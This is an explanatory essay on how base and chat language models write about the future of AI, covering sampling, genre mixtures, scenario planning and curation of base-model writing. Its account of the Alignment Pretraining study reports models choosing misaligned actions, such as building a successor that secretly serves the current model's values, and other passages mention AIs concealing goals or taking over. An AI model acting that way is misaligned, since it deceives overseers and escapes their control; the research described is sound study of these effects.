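# Base models and instruction-tuned models as writers of AI futures

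## Base models, chat models and what a set of futures is for

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Developers train a base model only on that task, using a very large collection of documents. To make a chat model, they train a base model further to follow instructions and answer as an assistant. Researchers also call chat models "instruction-tuned" or "aligned". ChatGPT and Claude are chat models, and most people who use language models have never used any other kind. Both base and chat models can write accounts of the future, including the future of AI, but they do so differently.

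Someone who wants an account of AI in 2035 from a base model might type the top of a newspaper article, with a headline about a vote on licensing AI systems, the dateline "London, 14 March 2035", and half an opening sentence. The model then adds whatever is likely to come next in such an article, perhaps the result of the vote, a minister's remark and a paragraph about the company that lobbied against the law. If the headline reads like a tabloid's, the rest probably will too. Web pages often end in reader comments or links to other stories, so the output may drift into those.

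The same person would give a chat model an instruction such as "Write a scenario for AI in 2035". The model's task is then to answer a request well, and its output will probably look like an answer, with a title and a section each on work, medicine and government. The same instruction would work badly with a base model, because it resembles a line from an exam paper and a likely continuation is the next exam question.

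Base and chat models are awkward to compare because people must prompt them differently. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how several versions of one model continued short stories. The base version received only the story's opening, while the chat versions also received an instruction to continue it, all inside a chat template (the markup that separates a user's words from the assistant's). The paper therefore treats any change between the base version and the first tuned one as the combined effect of the extra training and the different prompt. The 2035 example has the same problem, since a news report and an instruction would draw different texts even from a single model.

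### How a model produces a text

Models work in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given all the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The prefix is the text that a person supplies, and the continuation is the text that the model adds. The probability of a continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If a continuation has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, its probability is 0.01. The probability of a full page is the product of several hundred such numbers, so any particular page is extremely improbable, even if it reads as ordinary.

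The program writes by sampling. It draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, computes new probabilities and draws again. An early draw can determine much of what follows. If the licensing law fails in the first sentence, the rest of the article will be about a failed law. Running the same prefix a hundred times therefore produces a hundred articles that can differ widely.

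A setting called temperature, written $T$, controls how closely the draws follow the most probable tokens. The program raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and then divides by the total, so that the results again add up to 1:

$$p_i'=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Say that only three words could come next in the sentence about the vote:

| Next word | $T=0.5$ | $T=1$ | $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
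| passed | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| rejected | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| postponed | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

A temperature below 1 sharpens the probabilities and a temperature above 1 flattens them, but neither changes which words are more likely than others. A high temperature also raises the probability of the many thousands of tokens in a real vocabulary that would make no sense at this point, which limits how much variety it can add. At $T=1$ the draws follow the model's own probabilities. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, used that setting when they had models play rock-paper-scissors, and did not exclude even the least likely tokens.

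### From base model to chat model

Pretraining is the first, long phase of training, and post-training is everything after it. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference optimization then trains it towards answers preferred by people, or by a model used in their place. In one form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to people's choices between answers and train the language model to score well on it. In another, direct preference optimization (DPO), they skip the reward model and train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as sums or code that must pass tests.

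Li and colleagues used four checkpoints, or saved versions, of the open model OLMo 32B: the base model, then the model after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR. Meta trained the Llama 3.1 chat model that West and Potts tested differently, combining SFT and DPO with rejection sampling, which means drawing several answers and keeping the best. Because chat models are trained in different ways, a result for one training method may not hold for another.

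A chat model still computes probabilities for the next token, and the program still samples from them. Post-training only changes those probabilities, often by concentrating them on a few typical answers, an effect researchers call mode collapse.

### Range, tone and accuracy

The range, tone and accuracy of a model's futures are easy to confuse. Range is how much the futures differ across many samples. Tone is how dark they are. Accuracy is how well the model's claims, or the probabilities it gives, match what later happens. A change in one is weak evidence about the other two.

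A single answer doesn't show how varied a model's answers are. West and Potts asked models for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers from each. Meta's chat version of Llama answered "7" most of the time, while the base model came much closer to an even spread. Any one "7" is a perfectly good answer, so the difference only shows up across many answers. Similarly, a reader can't tell from one well-made scenario for 2035 what the model would have written in the next ninety-nine.

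It also matters whether the variety is within one answer or across many. When West and Potts asked for ten random numbers at once, the chat models' numbers became more evenly distributed overall, and three of the four larger chat models spread theirs more evenly than the base model did. This was partly because they avoided repeats, which a truly random process would not do. So asking for five scenarios in one answer tests something different from asking for one scenario in five separate requests, and a chat model may look much more varied when asked for all five at once.

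Some arithmetic shows how accuracy can rise while range falls. Suppose the licensing law has a 70% chance of passing, a 20% chance of failing and a 10% chance of postponement. A model that always writes that the law passes will be right 70% of the time, with no range at all. A model that samples the three outcomes at exactly their true rates will be right less often:

$$0.7^2+0.2^2+0.1^2=0.54$$

Yet twenty samples from this second model have an 88% chance of including at least one postponement ($1-0.9^{20}$), and the first model would never produce one. The second model is therefore more useful to someone who wants to know what else could happen, though the first is the better choice for someone who must place a single bet.

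The tone of a set of futures can also vary independently of its range. A hundred stories about the same cyberattack are dark and cover a narrow range, while a set of fifty paradises and fifty catastrophes covers a very wide range and has a middling average tone. A bleak tone also doesn't make a forecast more accurate, since accuracy depends on how things turn out.

West and Potts did find one such trade-off. Models that scored better on a public leaderboard of standard benchmarks tended to do worse on tasks that call for unpredictability. In a small contest among four-line poems, judges rated a base-model poem the most original on all four topics and never rated one the most pleasant. The leaderboard benchmarks mostly have fixed right answers and don't involve forecasting, so the result concerns range and pleasantness and doesn't show which models would predict the future more accurately.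 Most controlled comparisons of base and chat models have a similar limitation, because they use fiction, poems or probability questions. The evidence on AI futures in particular is mostly case reports.

### What planners ask of a set of scenarios

Whether a wide range of futures is worth having depends on what they are for. Scenario planners have thought about this for decades. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2018) reviewed more than 400 full and partial definitions and found more agreement than the field's reputation for confusion suggests. A scenario is a plausible story about the future and the outside forces at work in it, and it is part of a set of meaningful alternatives.

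Several lists describe what makes such a set good, but none is final, because *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method* (Curnin, Brooks and Brooks, 2025) notes that there is little research on the question. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) takes a useful list from earlier planning literature and makes it precise enough for a computer to apply. Four of its criteria apply to individual scenarios. A scenario must be plausible, meaning only that it could happen. It must be internally consistent. In the paper's example, an oil embargo needs a united cartel, so a story in which the cartel breaks up while the embargo stays in force fails. The scenario must also be relevant to a decision that someone faces, and it must challenge the organization by departing from what it already expects.

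The fifth criterion, which applies to the set as a whole, is that the scenarios must be differentiated, meaning different in structure rather than variations on one base case. *Polyscene* names a few drivers, such as whether the cartel holds together and whether war breaks out, and treats two stories as different scenarios only if the drivers end up with different values. If the only driver were whether the licensing law passes, a hundred sampled articles in which it passes would count as one scenario, however much their prose varied.

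The standard example is the oil company Shell in the early 1970s, and the best-known account comes from Pierre Wack, who ran the planning work. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) describes the first attempt as a disappointment. The 1971 set had four scenarios: one free of surprises, one in which oil-producing governments tripled their tax take, one with low economic growth, and one in which coal and nuclear power displaced oil. The set covered a wide range and each story was consistent, but Shell's managers could not use it because it laid out raw uncertainties and gave them no basis for judgement. Unsorted samples from a base model could easily fail in the same way.

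So the planners studied what each oil-producing country stood to gain. Saudi Arabia would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, which gave it a reason to leave oil in the ground. In September 1972 the planners presented two families of scenarios. The A family, which they thought most likely, had an oil supply disruption in 1975, followed by three different responses. The B family assumed, as most managers did, that there would somehow be enough oil.

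Wack's team wrote the B family of scenarios to show what business as usual would require, though they did not believe in it. One of these, the "three-miracles" scenario, needed huge oil finds everywhere at once, oil-producing countries willing to run down their reserves for their customers' benefit, and no war or accident to strain a system without spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding the necessary reserves at 30% for each oil region. If there were only three such regions, and their results were independent, the chance of success in all of them would be $0.3^3$, or under 3%. According to Wack, the B family won top management's attention because it undermined the assumptions many of them relied on.

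War and an embargo came in the autumn of 1973, about two years before the scenario's date. Wack's article encourages a little the reading that this was a successful forecast, but he also reports that no more than a third of Shell's main decision centres had been acting on the 1972 scenarios. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on Shell's scenario archives, treats the story as partly legend. It says the scenarios were also meant to convince managers, governments and the public that big oil companies had a lasting role. Shell is thus weak evidence that scenarios predict well. An article in Harvard Business Review (2013) argued that prediction was never really the purpose of Shell's method.

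The Shell case does show how an unlikely scenario can be useful. Each event added to a story about the future makes the whole story less likely, just as each added token makes a page of text less likely. Planners who kept only likely stories would therefore discard almost every detailed one. They need stories that could happen and would change a decision. A model that produces a wider range of futures can therefore help a planner even if its forecasts are no better, or somewhat worse, as long as some of the extra futures meet the other criteria.

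Governments now use such sets for AI. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five scenarios. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) summarizes them as ranging from a "slow burn", in which AI is widely used but tightly limited, to a world in which AI systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and conceal goals of their own. Departments should test a plan against each of the five to see where it fails. The government's chief scientific adviser says the scenarios are not predictions. Even a single scenario can mix good and bad outcomes. In the fourth, health advances greatly, but a large share of office and professional workers lose their jobs.

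Asking for plausible futures may not produce much range, even from people. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) tested one step of the usual workshop method, in which participants set high and low extremes for an outcome such as deaths from further waves of coronavirus. They asked one group for "probable" extremes, another for "plausible" ones and a third for "surprising" ones. The first two groups gave similar values, and the third gave significantly more extreme ones. A follow-up found that participants understood "probable" and "plausible" in similar ways. If chat models also treat the words alike, which this experiment did not test, then anyone who prompts them for "plausible scenarios" is asking for a narrower set than most planners want.

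## How a base model continues a document about the future

The unfinished sentence "By the spring of 2035, AI systems were running most of" could open a newspaper feature, a novel or an essay about the economy, and each would continue differently. So a base model's account of 2035 depends first on what kind of document the sentence seems to belong to, and then on what usually happens in documents of that kind.

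### From a prefix to a kind of document

A base model learns to identify genres without explicit instruction because of how developers score its predictions. For each token of a real document, the training program takes the probability $p$ that the model gave to that token, calculates a penalty of $-\ln p$, and adjusts the model to make the penalty smaller. The penalty is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 for a probability of 0.1. Clues about where a document comes from make its next words easier to predict, so training tends to produce a model that responds to them.

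Some clues concern the genre. Datelines and quotations from ministers are common in news reports, while a character's private thoughts are common in novels. Others concern the author, since spelling can suggest a country and jargon a profession. Others concern the date: a text that treats a certain phone or prime minister as new probably comes from that year. Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, gives the ideal way to combine such clues:

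$$P(\text{genre}\mid\text{prefix})\propto P(\text{genre})\times P(\text{prefix}\mid\text{genre})$$

A genre is likely if it is common in the training text and its documents often begin like this one. The same is true of authors and dates.

Often the clues leave several genres open. Suppose that half of the training documents with openings like the 2035 sentence are news. A model that treated all of them as news would pay heavy penalties on the other half. It does best by spreading its probability in the right proportions, and the future it writes is then a mixture:

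$$P(\text{future}\mid\text{prefix})=\sum_{\text{genres}}P(\text{genre}\mid\text{prefix})\times P(\text{future}\mid\text{genre},\text{prefix})$$

Here "future" stands for some event in the continuation, such as a catastrophe caused by AI. The first factor is the weight of each genre, and the second is how often the event occurs in continuations of that genre. A reader could recover the total by sorting a thousand finished continuations into news, fiction and essays and counting the catastrophes in each pile, so the formula doesn't require the model to contain a list of genres.

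### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. They compare the plain opening with the same opening under a newswire dateline.

| Genre | Weight, plain opening | Weight, with dateline | Share with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2% |
| Fiction | 0.3 | 0.05 | 40% |
| Essay | 0.2 | 0.05 | 30% |

With the plain opening, catastrophe appears in 19% of continuations:

$$0.5\times0.02+0.3\times0.40+0.2\times0.30=0.19$$

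With the dateline, it appears in 5.3%:

$$0.9\times0.02+0.05\times0.40+0.05\times0.30=0.053$$

Adding the dateline reduces the share of continuations that describe a catastrophe from 19% to 5.3%, even though it contains no information about whether AI will be safe in 2035. The catastrophes came from the genres the model was imitating, so neither figure is an estimate of risk.

In every genre, the share of continuations that describe a catastrophe depends on what people choose to write about. A routine newspaper article presupposes that newspapers, readers and a parliament still exist, which excludes the worst futures however likely they are, so the 2% for news is not a forecast. Novels lean towards catastrophe because they need conflict. People often write essays about AI to warn or to promise something.

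The dateline can have this effect without being an extreme clue. The odds of news against fiction rise from 5:3 to 18:1, which requires the dateline to be about 11 times as common in news as in fiction. It has to be about 7 times as common in news as in essays.

Even after the dateline, two thirds of the remaining catastrophes come from fiction and essays, which together make up only a tenth of the continuations. Someone who finds five catastrophes in a hundred newswire continuations should therefore check whether those five still read like newswire, since some of them will probably have turned into short stories.

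A single continuation tends to settle into one genre, and this can happen as early as the first sentence. Suppose the first sentence drawn after the plain opening contains a character's thoughts, and such a sentence is 20 times as likely in fiction as in news or essays. The weight of fiction then rises from 0.3 to about 0.9. If the share of continuations with a catastrophe stays the same within each genre, the chance of a catastrophe in the rest of that continuation rises from 19% to about 37%. Other first sentences lower the chance, and the average over all first sentences is still 19%.

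### Base models as simulators

The best-known account of this behaviour is *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous researcher janus. It concerns models trained only to predict, which janus calls "GPT" for short. janus argues that it is misleading to think of such a model as an agent with goals or as an oracle that tries to give true answers, as many people did at the time. Training rewards a model for matching its documents, and their writers were often wrong, joking or making things up, so the model was, in janus's words, "not optimized to be correct but rather realistic".

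janus proposes the word "simulator" for the model and "simulacra" for whatever appears in its text, such as a character, a news agency or a whole society in 2035. The comparison is with physics. When a student fails an exam, nobody concludes that the laws of physics haven't mastered the course, although those laws governed everything the student did. Likewise, a pessimistic narrator in a continuation is evidence about that narrator. The same model will produce an optimistic one after a different prefix.

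This makes it hard to define what a base model "expects" from AI. The probabilities it assigns to continuations change with the prefix. *Simulators* criticizes people for drawing general conclusions about a model from behaviour that depends on the prompt. It quotes a user who told a model to simulate a very smart version of itself and then got the correct answer at once. On the simulator account, the user had changed the apparent author of the reply. By the same reasoning, a prefix that suggests a careful economist should lead to a different description of 2035 from one that suggests an angry commenter.

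Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, had already described GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, as a "multiverse generator". They argue that a text can continue in many ways both because the words so far fit several situations (interpretational multiplicity) and because a single situation can develop in several ways (dynamic multiplicity). These correspond to the two factors in the mixture formula. In the 2035 example, interpretational multiplicity covers whether the sentence opens a novel, and dynamic multiplicity covers whether the AI in that novel turns on its makers.

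Branches multiply quickly, since four continuations at each of five points give $4^5=1{,}024$ paths. Reynolds and McDonell built a writing interface for exploring such trees, and the tool Loom follows the same approach. Someone studying the future needs paths that differ in ways that could really happen, not just a large number of them, and the multiverse picture doesn't show whether they do.

janus raises some of the difficulties too. A model learns from a limited sample of text, and many different rules could fit that sample equally well while disagreeing about anything outside it. Accounts of 2035 are a clear case, because no real text from 2035 exists to correct them. A few pages of text also leave out most of what caused the events they describe. A model may have learned very well how articles about AI laws usually go on, and still have learned little about what makes such laws pass.

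Another difficulty is that a document may state an outcome before the reasoning behind it. A newspaper puts the result of a vote in its headline, so a model that writes the article from the top must sample the result before it has produced any reasoning about it. The rest of the article then explains that result. *Simulators* makes a similar objection to asking a model for a research solution from the distant future, since a finished article rarely follows the steps that led to the answer. janus advises prompting for a process that seeks the truth. For AI futures, that might be the working notes of a forecaster who lists past cases before giving a probability. Such notes could draw more on what the model has learned about the world than a news story does, but the simulator account alone can't show that they would be accurate.

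### Wrong dates and weak prefixes

No base model has seen a genuine newspaper from 2035. Any training document with that dateline was a story, a planning exercise, a forecast or a misprint. The worked example assumed that a newswire dateline makes news more likely. The dateline's format does, but its year makes fiction more likely. If the year had the stronger effect, the weights might be 0.3 for news, 0.6 for fiction and 0.1 for essays. Catastrophe would then appear in about 28% of continuations, more than with no dateline. The relative strength of the two effects probably differs from model to model, and finding it requires sampling.

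A base model also tends to place an undated text too early. People keep writing about any given month for years afterwards, so the last months before the model's training data ends are thinly covered. One early user of the base version of GPT-4 reported in 2023 that it usually assumed the year was 2020 or 2021. An essay on "the next five years of AI" could then be largely about years that have already passed. Stronger clues about the date in the prefix help reduce this error. In janus's *Prophecies*, a collection made with base models, the dates on a long list of quotations run from the past into the future, so a later date is the obvious continuation.

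A base model usually continues a weak prefix with weak writing. Clichés, vague claims and mistakes are evidence about the prefix's author, and the most likely continuation is more writing by the same author. A model that could produce a sharp analysis of a licensing law probably won't do so after an opening that reads like filler on an advertising site. The problem can also grow as the model writes, because each clumsy sentence it samples is further evidence of a clumsy author.

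A person who tries ten weak prefixes and gets ten dull futures has learned little about what the model can write. A more specific opening might name the committee, the disputed clause and the company that objects to it. These details give the model better evidence that the author is knowledgeable, but they also fix part of the future in advance.

### How the training text changes the result

In the mixture formula, the share of catastrophes within a genre comes from the training text. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested how strongly text about AI affects what a model later predicts about AI. It compared four base models of the same design, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then, in a phase called midtraining, on 50 billion tokens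 of longer and better documents.

The first model trained on ordinary data. For the second, the researchers used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, along with text about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This removed about 9% of the pretraining data, which the researchers replaced by repeating other documents. The other two models trained on the ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. In one set the AI chose the misaligned action, meaning one that served its own ends against its developers' wishes, and in the other it chose the aligned action. Other language models wrote both sets, which included news articles, research papers, science fiction and film plots.

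To test the results, the researchers told each model that it was an AI and gave it 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with two possible actions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles, podcasts and textbooks about AI safety. One question comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI system designs its own successor. The model must choose between a successor that follows its developers' goals and one that appears to but actually serves the current model's values.

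| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the article questions but not those in the textbook questions. The good examples worked on both sets of questions, so the model had learned more than particular answers. The bad examples made no difference on the textbook questions.

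Choosing at random between two actions would give 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% and the 51% after the bad examples are both close to chance. Variations on the experiment gave clearer evidence. When Tice and colleagues added the bad examples only during midtraining, the rate of misaligned choices on the article questions rose to 67%. When they added them only in a last, short stretch of training, it rose to 74%. Good examples in that last stretch lowered the rate to 1%. In these base models, late text had a larger effect than the same kind of text spread through the whole of training.

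These figures all measure which of two actions a model predicts an AI assistant would take, not what stories the model writes. A model could choose the aligned action nine times in ten and still write novels in which AI takes over, because that often happens in novels about AI. The experiment makes it plausible that text about AI also affects the AI futures a base model writes, but it didn't test this.

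Lessons may also not transfer easily between fiction and these questions. Tice and colleagues trained models on stories with admirable AI characters, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. The stories had much less effect than the documents about high-stakes choices. The researchers suggest this is because most of the text in stories is plot and scenery, and because the other documents were more like the test.

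The effects partly survived post-training, in which all four models went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. Oddly, the model trained on bad examples throughout did better than the ordinary one, at 21%. When the bad examples came only at the end of base training, the figure was above 40%. The researchers have no firm explanation for why bad examples didn't always make the model worse.

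Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found a less durable effect when the subject was compassion for animals. They trained a small Llama model on about 3,000 synthetic documents that linked AI assistants with such compassion. This model scored 77% on a test of compassion for animals, against 40% for a model trained on questions and answers. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training. The comparison also favoured the documents, because they contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the questions and answers.

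Two base models given the same prefix about the future of AI can write catastrophic continuations at different rates because their developers filtered or added different training text. This can happen even if neither developer intended to change how the model writes about the future.

### How raw current base models are

Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* (2026), the announcement of a large open model, states that most models released as base models were trained on some instruction data as well as ordinary documents. Instruction data consists of examples of requests followed by suitable answers.

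Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a well-documented case. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion tokens of midtraining and a final stage on long documents. The team put instruction data and "thinking traces" (worked-out chains of reasoning) into the midtraining text to prepare the model for post-training. Midtraining is less than 2% of the total, but if the finding about late text also holds for instruction data, it could have a larger effect than its size suggests.

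A base model whose training data includes many instructions with answers may respond to "Write a scenario for AI in 2035" by writing the scenario, as an assistant would, instead of adding another exam question.

Arcee AI released Trinity-Large-TrueBase, a checkpoint meant to avoid the problem. The company saved this version of its large model after 10 trillion tokens of training, none of them instruction data. It did so before "annealing", a late phase in which developers make smaller adjustments to the model, usually while moving to better data. On the download page, Arcee AI recommends the checkpoint for research and further training. The company's chief technology officer, who is not a neutral judge, told VentureBeat that it was already one of the best-performing base models in the world.

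However, TrueBase was probably trained on some machine-written text. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 20 trillion tokens, for which the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text. About 6.5 trillion of these are rewritten web pages, some turned into questions and answers and others given the tone of a teacher. The dataset had three phases, with more mathematics and code in the later ones but otherwise the same mixture. TrueBase comes from the first phase. If that phase had a proportional share of the synthetic text, roughly 4 trillion of its 10 trillion tokens were synthetic.

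A rewritten page may keep the facts of the original but lose its voice. A base model's range of futures depends on distinguishing an angry blog from a government report, so training on rewritten pages could narrow that range. This is a reasonable suspicion, but none of these technical reports measures the effect.

The web now contains many pages that chatbots wrote, and many more on which people discuss chatbots. Brazilek and Tidmarsh write that the usual assistant character increasingly reflects such pages, but they give no measurement. The mixture formula shows how these pages could lead a base model to imitate a chat model, even though the base model has had no training as an assistant. If chatbot-style scenarios are added to the invented example as a fourth genre, with a weight of 0.2 and a catastrophe share of 5%, and the other weights shrink to make room, catastrophe falls from 19%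 to about 16% of continuations. A bland title such as "AI in 2035: Five Scenarios" might give the new genre a weight of 0.8, which would lower the figure to about 8%.

Several strong base checkpoints are nevertheless public:

| Checkpoint | Parameters | Training tokens | What its developers disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Base | 32 billion | About 6 trillion | Instruction data in midtraining; earlier checkpoints and all data public |
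| Trinity-Large-TrueBase | 398 billion | 10 trillion | No instruction data; taken before annealing |
| Trinity-Large-Base | 398 billion | 17 trillion | All pretraining phases, including annealing |
| Trinity Mini Base Pre Anneal | 26 billion | 8.8 trillion | Taken before annealing; much mathematics and code |

The two large Trinity checkpoints come from the same training run, and both use about 13 billion parameters per token. Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Base*, the page for the later checkpoint, describes it as coming before any instruction tuning. A model described this way could still have been trained on instruction examples during pretraining, so the description alone doesn't show that it is raw.

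Arcee AI's *Trinity Mini Base Pre Anneal* describes the smaller checkpoint, which is easier to run than TrueBase but may be less raw. It was trained on 8.8 trillion tokens, which exactly matches the first two phases of its training plan, and according to VentureBeat, instruction data typically enters in the second and third phases.

Ettinger and colleagues released every intermediate checkpoint of Olmo 3, so a researcher can go back to one from before midtraining. The training data is also public, so a researcher can look up what kinds of document mention AI in 2035, which would help to explain a strange continuation. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3 outperforms Marin, Apertus and K2-V2, which are also base models with open data.

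Some companies release a chat model without its base model. Qwen 3 32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, performs similarly to Olmo 3's reasoning model, but Ettinger and colleagues note that it has no released base version, so researchers can't compare the futures it writes before and after post-training.

Instruction data also complicates comparisons between a base model and its chat version. A base model that has already learned some of an assistant's manner may write a narrower range of futures than a strictly raw model would. Comparing it with its chat version would then understate the total effect of assistant-style training.

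## What base models have written about AI, and how much of it people selected

People produced most of the published base-model writing about AI by sampling a lot of text, keeping a small part of it, and often feeding that part back to the model before sampling again. A published passage therefore proves that the model could write it, but it's weak evidence of how often the model would do so.

### Poems about being an AI

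*I Am Code* (Katz, Morgenthau and Rich, 2023) presents poems by code-davinci-002, which janus describes as the base model of GPT-3.5. In early 2022, Katz, Morgenthau and Rich's friend Dan Selsam, an OpenAI scientist, showed them a model that could write poems, and they spent much of the next year collecting its work. The poems describe the model's birth, its alienation among people, its awakening as an artist and its vendetta against mankind, then offer peace to the humans it expects to replace.

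The friends began with headings such as "Here is a Philip Larkin poem about people:", which the model continued with a poem. Later headings named code-davinci-002 as the poet and gave topics such as its desires or its relationship with humans. Headings like these make the model likely to write in the voice of a science-fiction robot, since robots that describe their desires mostly appear in science fiction. In *The tortured ‘I’ in AI*, an extract from the book in Daily Maverick, one of the editors wonders whether the model was just doing its best "evil robot" act.

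The poems varied. An early selection that Rich published in 2022 has two under the same heading about the model's desires. In one, the machine wants to be free of humans and their petty concerns so that it can pursue its own goals. In the other, it wants to do its job and be loved. Elsewhere in the selection, robots rule the Earth with an iron fist, and an AI calls itself a kindred soul that wants to make the world better.

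The editors almost always set the temperature to 0.7 and the maximum length to 256 tokens. A temperature below 1 makes a model more predictable, so it doesn't explain the book's strangeness. Low temperatures also encourage repetition, which may be why one poem has the line "my creator is dead" nine times in a row. The length limit is roughly 200 words, which is too short for a developed scenario.

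Selection probably explains more. By August 2022 one editor was reading hundreds of the model's poems a day. That autumn the three decided to compile a book of its "dark and troubling poetry". They didn't change a word of any poem, but they told the model which ones they liked best and asked for more like them. The same editor accepts that they might have ended up with a different book if they had kept and praised the most cheerful poems.

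The extract also contrasts code-davinci-002 with ChatGPT, quoting a few sugary lines in which ChatGPT promises to serve humanity. This compares a typical ChatGPT answer with a favourite chosen from a very large number of code-davinci-002 poems. The requests also differed, since ChatGPT was asked to write about humans and code-davinci-002 about how it felt about them. The contrast fits what many users noticed at the time, but it can't show how different the two models' ordinary poems were.

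### How much selection can do

Rich estimated that the early selection excluded about 90% of the output, which was boring, repetitive or plagiarized. The output came from code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002. OpenAI had tuned text-davinci-002 to follow instructions, so the figure doesn't measure a base model alone.

Throwing away nine poems in ten can change the tone of the rest even if nobody is looking for dark poems. Suppose that a fifth of all the poems are dark, and that an editor who only wants interesting ones keeps 30% of the dark poems and 5% of the others. The editor then keeps a tenth of everything, but 60% of the kept poems are dark:

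$$\frac{0.2\times0.30}{0.2\times0.30+0.8\times0.05}=0.6$$

People who make longer texts with base models usually choose among continuations many times. In janus's tool Loom, according to *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation: Selections from the Work*, a model generates a chosen number of continuations of a chosen length, and the user sifts through them.

Suppose that 10% of continuations are dark and that a curator samples four in each round. The chance that at least one of the four is dark is 34%:

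$$1-0.9^4=0.344$$

Over ten rounds the curator sees forty continuations, and the chance of at least one dark one is 98.5%:

$$1-0.9^{40}=0.985$$

A curator who likes dark text will almost certainly find some. All four continuations are dark in only one round in 10,000, so a curator who dislikes dark text can avoid it just as easily. The table compares three curators who use the same model for ten rounds.

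| Curator | Chance that a kept passage is dark | Chance of three or more dark passages in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 10% | 7% |
| Takes a dark one if there is one | 34% | 73% |
| Avoids dark ones if possible | 0.01% | Almost zero |

These figures assume that the share of dark continuations stays at 10%. In practice each kept passage joins the prefix and becomes evidence about what kind of document this is. Suppose that documents with this opening come in two kinds: bleak ones, in which 60% of passages are dark, and ordinary ones, in which 5% are. If one document in eleven is bleak, dark passages make up 10% of the total. Bayes' theorem then gives the effect of each dark passage that the curator keeps:

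| Dark passages kept so far | Chance that the next continuation is dark | Chance that at least one of four is dark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 34% |
| 1 | 35% | 82% |
| 2 | 56% | 96% |
| 3 | 60% | 97% |

After two such choices, the model writes dark text more than half the time, even if the curator chooses at random from then on. These numbers are invented, but the editors of *I Am Code* could have started the same process when they asked for more poems like their favourites.

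Selection is less powerful when the model rarely writes what the curator wants. If one continuation in a thousand is dark, a curator who reads forty has about a 4% chance of finding a dark one. Reading many more can make up for this. An editor who reads 300 poems a day for a month will see 9,000, and should expect about nine of a kind that occurs once in a thousand.

### Quotations from the future

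janus has been open about how much a curator contributes. *Language Ex Machina*, which janus made with code-davinci-002, is an essay about language and machines that began from nothing but its first heading. janus chose among continuations in Loom, made a few small edits and called the result "not raw but curated". Although janus wrote almost none of the words, most of the ideas were ones janus already held and had never typed in. This is less mysterious than it sounds. Choosing one of four continuations ten times picks out one path from about a million ($4^{10}$), which leaves plenty of room for a curator's own opinions.

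Some readers found the essay profound. One objected that its links led nowhere, its quotation from the physicist Richard Feynman was fake and the rest was "fog". janus replied that every passage was there for a reason, but the reader would not take this on trust.

The *Prophecies* page applies a similar method to the future. It presents dated quotations about language, books and thinking machines. The early ones come from writers such as Ovid, Milton and the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote about "ultraintelligent" machines in the 1960s. The later ones are invented, but are often attributed to real people.

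In an entry for 2025, a company's computer briefs each executive in an automated board meeting. In other entries, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a real AI safety organization, runs an AI called Mu that searches for ideas to protect humanity. The institute keeps a device ready in case Mu turns murderous. By the summer of 2026, Mu seems to be rewriting history. On 13 August, Google, Microsoft and other large companies vanish from the web, and a superhuman AI begins to write its autobiography through people's minds.

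Some entries are lighter in tone, including jokes about a browser plug-in that explains soap operas until it starts explaining itself, and a diary entry from 2026 whose writer is no longer afraid of deep learning. But most are about stories that alter reality and minds made of text. The real quotations, which janus also chose, are about similar things. If the list had begun with economists and trade unionists, the entries about 2026 would probably have been different.

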